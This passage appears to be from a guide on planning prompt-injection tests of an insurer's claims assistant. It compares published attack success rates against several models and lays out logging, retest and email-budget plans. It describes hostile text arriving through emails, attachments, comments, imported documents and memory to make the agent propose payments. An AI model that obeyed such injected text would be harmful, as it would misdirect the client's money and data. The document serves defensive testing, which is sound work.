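| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

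The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% because Gray Swan improved the attacker. A client who saw only the earlier figure would have thought the model fairly robust in these scenarios.

Anthropic objects that these conditions favour the attacker. Shade trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with each attempt. That is a good reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast for a live system. But the objection doesn't support the 2.68% figure, because the earlier attacker had also trained on the same 40 scenarios.

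Results look much better on a fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan built a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and model developers. It chose attacks from its public competitions that had worked against several models. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. After 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the most robust of the other companies' models and between 24% and 53% for most of them. The same document therefore reports both 1.0% and 56.87% for Fable 5.1, and differences in the attacks account for much of the gap.

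Even benchmarks change over time. In July, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts. By September, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added, the figure was 4.8%. Anthropic had also begun requiring outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

The July article also raised the question of whether Opus 5 had solved prompt injection in browsers, since no attack had succeeded in 129 scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on. In September, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.3%. But attempts in the same environment are similar, and counting each environment once raises the bound to 2.7%. The attacks had also come from tests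 against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so neither bound applies to an attack designed against the current safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It says that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and the same reasoning applies to injection tests.

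### Which published figures still apply

Most published results describe models developers have already replaced. Anthropic reported in July that the success rate of browser attacks, with no safeguards in place, had fallen from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's newest Fable model for only ten weeks before *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later.

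Results for an older model still matter to a client who runs it, and the insurer runs Opus 4.8. The published results for Opus 4.8 vary widely. In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 5.5% after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In the September coding test, Anthropic's classifiers sent about 64% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came from those requests. This implies that nearly nine in ten of the hostile requests that Opus 4.8 handled in that test succeeded. Neither test involved insurance claims, so the insurer has to measure the rate on its own application.

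### Recording the model, the settings and the guardrails

That rerouting is also why testers must record which model answered. In a test labelled Fable 5.1 that used the earlier Shade attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses. Testers should save both the model identifier the application requested and, if the host supplies it, the one returned with each response.

Defaults can mislead experienced testers too. Anthropic disclosed that some of Gray Swan's earlier runs "without thinking" had used thinking after all, because the API had started to switch it on when nobody set the parameter. The insurer's application should therefore set every option explicitly. For each run, the log should contain:

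- the model, host and Region
- the thinking, effort and sampling settings
- the versions of the system prompt, tools and document store
- the state of memory at the start
- which guardrails were on, and what each one did

The inventory already calls for one round with the insurer's filters on and one with them off, and the testers should report both success rates. The probes in the coding test cut Opus 5's per-attempt success rate by four-fifths, but the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. A filter like that gives staff more time to notice the attack, but it should not be the payment queue's only protection.

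Adding a guardrail can occasionally make a system less safe. None of the stronger attacker's attempts worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The successful attacks came through requests that a safety classifier had diverted to an older model, Opus 4.8. The two models' results are not quite comparable, because the diverted requests may have contained the more dangerous attacks. Still, the result is a good reason to include some runs with every guardrail in its normal position.

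### How serious is an attack that rarely works?

Testers should rate a finding mainly by what the agent could reach. An injection that works 1% of the time and exposes other people's medical reports matters more than one that works every time but only makes the assistant reply in rhyme. An attacker who sends 100 emails, each with a 1% chance of working, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

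The success rate still affects how urgent the repair is, because somebody may notice the attacker before the attack works. Anthropic is right that repeated attempts increase the risk of detection, but a client should check this for its own system. In the example, the testers count the hostile emails they send before the monitoring staff raise an alert. If staff react after 20, an attack with a 2% success rate has a 33% chance of working before then. If nobody reacts to any of the 300, the insurer can't count on detection to limit the attacker.

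A report could word a finding like this: "An outsider can make the assistant propose a payment. The attack worked in 3 of 90 attempts, and staff did not notice." The claims department can understand that without knowing anything about language models.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions and tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test included, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A client who upgraded based on the injection results alone could miss this second finding.

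Model providers publish lists of changes that can help with this decision. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* covers differences from Opus 5 in unattended tasks and in the handling of text pasted into user messages. The claims assistant puts strangers' emails into its prompts, so the insurer would want to retest that handling. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists approvals and instructions written for earlier models among the subjects that need attention. If a system prompt tells the assistant to wait for a claims handler, a new model may respond differently to that instruction.

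The contract could include this clause:

> **Retests.** The client tells the tester before changing the model, system prompt, tools, tool permissions, document sources, memory or guardrails. The tester repeats the saved attacks that the change could affect and writes new ones for any new text source or action. If the client changes the model or adds a tool that can send data out or move money, the tester runs new attacks against every entry point. Earlier results do not apply to the changed system until the retest is complete.

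A retest of a repair also needs enough attempts. If an attack worked 30% of the time before the repair, nine clean repeats make it unlikely that the attack still works that often. But if the 30% comes from three successes in ten tries, the true rate could easily have been 10%, which calls for 29 clean repeats. The testers should then reword the attack, in case the repair only blocks the original wording.

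### A fixed test or continuous testing?

A two-week test gives skilled people time to study the application and adapt their attacks. Its end date makes permissions and clean-up manageable. But its result can go out of date within weeks. Fable 5.2, for example, came ten weeks after Fable 5.1.

Continuous testing usually means that software sends attacks every night or after every change. It is good at catching attacks that used to be blocked but now work. Gray Swan regularly runs new competitions and updates its benchmark as models and attacks change, which supports the general idea, although it tests models rather than one company's mailbox. However, a nightly run tends to become a fixed set of old attacks, and a long series of passes can look like much stronger evidence than it is. Continuous testing also leaves hostile text in logs and memory all year and keeps triggering the provider's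 abuse detection.

For the claims assistant, a yearly test by people and a short automated retest after each change seems better. For the retest, the insurer could keep the 20 most informative attacks and run each three times, for a total of 60 runs per change. A company that changes its agent every day would need to automate more.

Anthropic's permission ends on 12 March, or earlier if the insurer changes the model, but a model change is when the insurer most needs a retest. In January, the insurer should therefore ask Anthropic to allow a stated number of retests over the following year, including on successor models.

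### A test budget for the claims assistant

The insurer can send at most 300 emails under both its own limits and Anthropic's permission. If it sent them all to one entry point, it would have a 95% chance of finding a flaw that shows up in 1% of attempts. But the assistant reads text from several places, and a model's resistance can differ between them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported few failures when attackers typed directly into the chat and more when the attack came through tools and outside content.

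Most attempts in the budget below go to the routes that any stranger can use. Anthropic's permission mentions only email, so the insurer has to get ticket comments and imported documents added to it before the test. Attempts through comments and documents also use up emails, because the assistant starts work only when an email arrives.

| Where the hostile text enters | Attempts | Emails | Upper bound if no attempt succeeds |
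|---|---|---|---|
| Text of an email | 90 | 90 | 3.3% |
| Attachments and photographs | 60 | 60 | 4.9% |
| Garages' comments on test tickets | 30 | 30 | 9.5% |
| Documents from the nightly import | 30 | 30 | 9.5% |
| Notes saved to memory, then a second claim | 15 | 30 | 18% |
| Repeats and rewrites of promising attacks, with filters on | As needed | 50 | None |
| Checks after the clean-up | As needed | 10 | None |

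The attempts with a bound run with the insurer's own filters off, and each uses a new text. The bounds are for both canary actions together. If only half of the 90 email texts aim at a payment, the bound for payments alone is 6.4%. The insurer may decide that a bound of 18% is too weak for memory and move attempts there from another row, but it should do so before the test.

At 40 emails a day, the first 290 take eight working days, from 1 to 10 March. That leaves 11 March for delays. The last ten emails are reserved for the clean-up on 12 March.

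The testers can prepare without using up this allowance by running a thousand attempts overnight on the copy with an open-weight model, revising the texts that fail, and saving the best for Claude. Some will not work on Claude, but the 300 emails will contain attacks that have already worked on at least one model. Attacks with jailbreak wording can be run only on the copy, so the testers must state in the report that the results for Claude do not cover them.

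If nothing works, the report could state the result for attachments like this:

> In 60 attempts with different attachments, the assistant never requested either action in Annex A. The testers knew the system prompt and tools, and the client's own filters were off. If these attempts were independent and typical of the attacks the client faces, the success rate is below 4.9% with 95% confidence. The attempts used Claude Opus 4.8 with the settings in the log and contained no jailbreak wording.

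If an email works on the first morning, the testers should not use all of the other 89 attempts to confirm it. They can resend the same text about ten times to estimate how reliably it works, check whether the same route leads to a payment proposal, and use the remaining attempts on entry points where they have found nothing yet.
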